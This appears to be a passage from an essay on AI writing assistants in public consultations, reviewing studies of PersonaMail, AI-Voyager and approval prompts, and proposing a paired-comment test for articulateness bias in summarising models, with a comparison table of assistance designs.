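
Sixteen people aged 23 to 32 tried PersonaMail in a study published in February 2026. Each wrote one email with Google's Gemini chatbot and then three with PersonaMail, which ran on the same model. They rated their PersonaMail emails 6.9 out of 7 and their chatbot emails 6.1, and found writing with PersonaMail less tiring. The first PersonaMail email took about 18 minutes, compared with 15 for the chatbot email, but the later ones took nine.

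The study shows that these users liked PersonaMail. Its evidence about time is weaker, because everyone used the chatbot first and then wrote similar emails with PersonaMail, so they had already practiced. The study can't show whether PersonaMail preserves anyone's voice, because the writers rated their own emails, no recipient read them, and Yao and colleagues didn't measure whether different people's emails became more alike.

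PersonaMail would also ask the vendor the wrong questions, such as how formal she is with the council rather than when people buy breakfast. Its time savings come mostly from reuse, and she may comment on one proposal in ten years. The labels are more promising. If the draft said "fewer customers come" and a label beside it read "loss of customers: partial", she could change the label to "total" without finding the English words.

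### Leaving the text alone

Some remedies don't require a better assistant. They differ mostly in who has to do the work.

A council could store what the participant originally typed or said beside the assisted version. This takes almost no effort and would show how much the model added, for instance when the original is just a rating. But it helps only if officials read the original, and they may not. In *AI-Voyager*, Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people a tool that answers questions about proposed AI laws and links each statement to the passage behind it. Users found the links reassuring but rarely opened them. The tool's editor also compares a user's draft with the original bill and labels the AI's changes as proposals. This is close to what a consultation needs, but the study didn't test it.

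Software could compare the two versions and alert an official only when a reason appears in just one of them, though models can miss small changes of meaning. Officials should probably see the original only when they need it, because the vendor's English might prejudice them.

Alternatively, the assistant could show the participant each change and ask for approval. This leaves the checking to the person least able to do it, and people approve too easily. Barari and colleagues had their chatbot tell another group how it had understood each answer and ask whether that was correct. People agreed with 96% of its classifications of their reasons for their view of the economy, but independent coders who read the same answers agreed with only 67%. In *Who Owns the Text?*, writers saw every suggestion in grey and decided whether to accept it, and some still accepted sentences that were more confident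 than the rest of their text.

Barari and colleagues suggest offering a choice of categories instead of a yes or no. The vendor might find it hard to reject a fluent paragraph, but she could easily say in her own language whether she would lose all, most or some of her morning customers. Asking her a few questions like this about her important claims would be better than asking her to approve 15 edits.

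The third option requires nothing of participants. The council, or the company that sells it the software, tests whether the reading model has an articulateness bias and corrects any bias it finds. The test uses pairs of comments that give the same reasons, one in plain prose and the other in polished prose. People should write the pairs, because a model might change the reasons along with the style. The testers then place one version at a time among a few thousand real comments, generate the summary and check whether it includes the comment's main point.

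Suppose they do this for 200 pairs, with these invented results:

| | Plain version survives | Plain version lost |
|---|---|---|
| Polished version survives | 70 | 50 |
| Polished version lost | 20 | 60 |

The polished versions survive 60% of the time and the plain ones 45%. The difference of 15 points depends only on the 70 pairs in which one version survived and the other didn't:

standard error = √(50 + 20 − (50 − 20)²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.04

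The true difference is then probably between 7 and 23 points, which is too large to ignore. The council could change its instructions, try another model or have people read the plainest comments, and then run the test again.

Such a test protects people who would never use an assistant, and it doesn't change anyone's words. But it can't recover what a participant left out. The most promising combination for the vendor is therefore to ask her a few concrete questions, let her speak or type her answers in any language she likes, and use a reading model that has passed a test on answers like hers. If officials want tidier text, they can then add light correction or translation and store her own words alongside it.

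### The designs compared

That recommendation rests more on reasoning than on trials, as the gaps in the table show. "Untested" means no experiment seems to have measured the effect for that kind of help. The table includes autocomplete for comparison because the best evidence on attitude shift comes from studies of it.

| Help | Quality gap | Spread between texts | Fidelity | Attitude shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
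| Light correction | Narrower for spelling, otherwise untested | Usually a narrower range of styles | Small changes, with occasional reversals of meaning | Untested |
| Rewriting | Much narrower for cohesion, as scored by a model | Narrower in style; depth of argument depends on the instruction | Some distortion, even from a full paragraph | Untested |
| Drafting from notes | Narrower when the assistant has the facts | Fewer unusual reasons when models write from notes | Almost as much distortion as from a bare rating | Untested |
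| Autocomplete | Occasional writers gained most from paragraph suggestions | Somewhat narrower | Texts move towards a biased assistant's side | Towards a biased assistant's side; untested for ordinary ones |
| Questions only | No sign of narrowing in surveys | Wording no more distinctive in surveys | Untested | Untested for writing; found in one study of spoken conversations |
| Spoken input | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
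| Personal assistant | Untested | Wider than with a shared assistant in theory, untested in practice | Untested, though writers feel more ownership if it copies their style | Untested |
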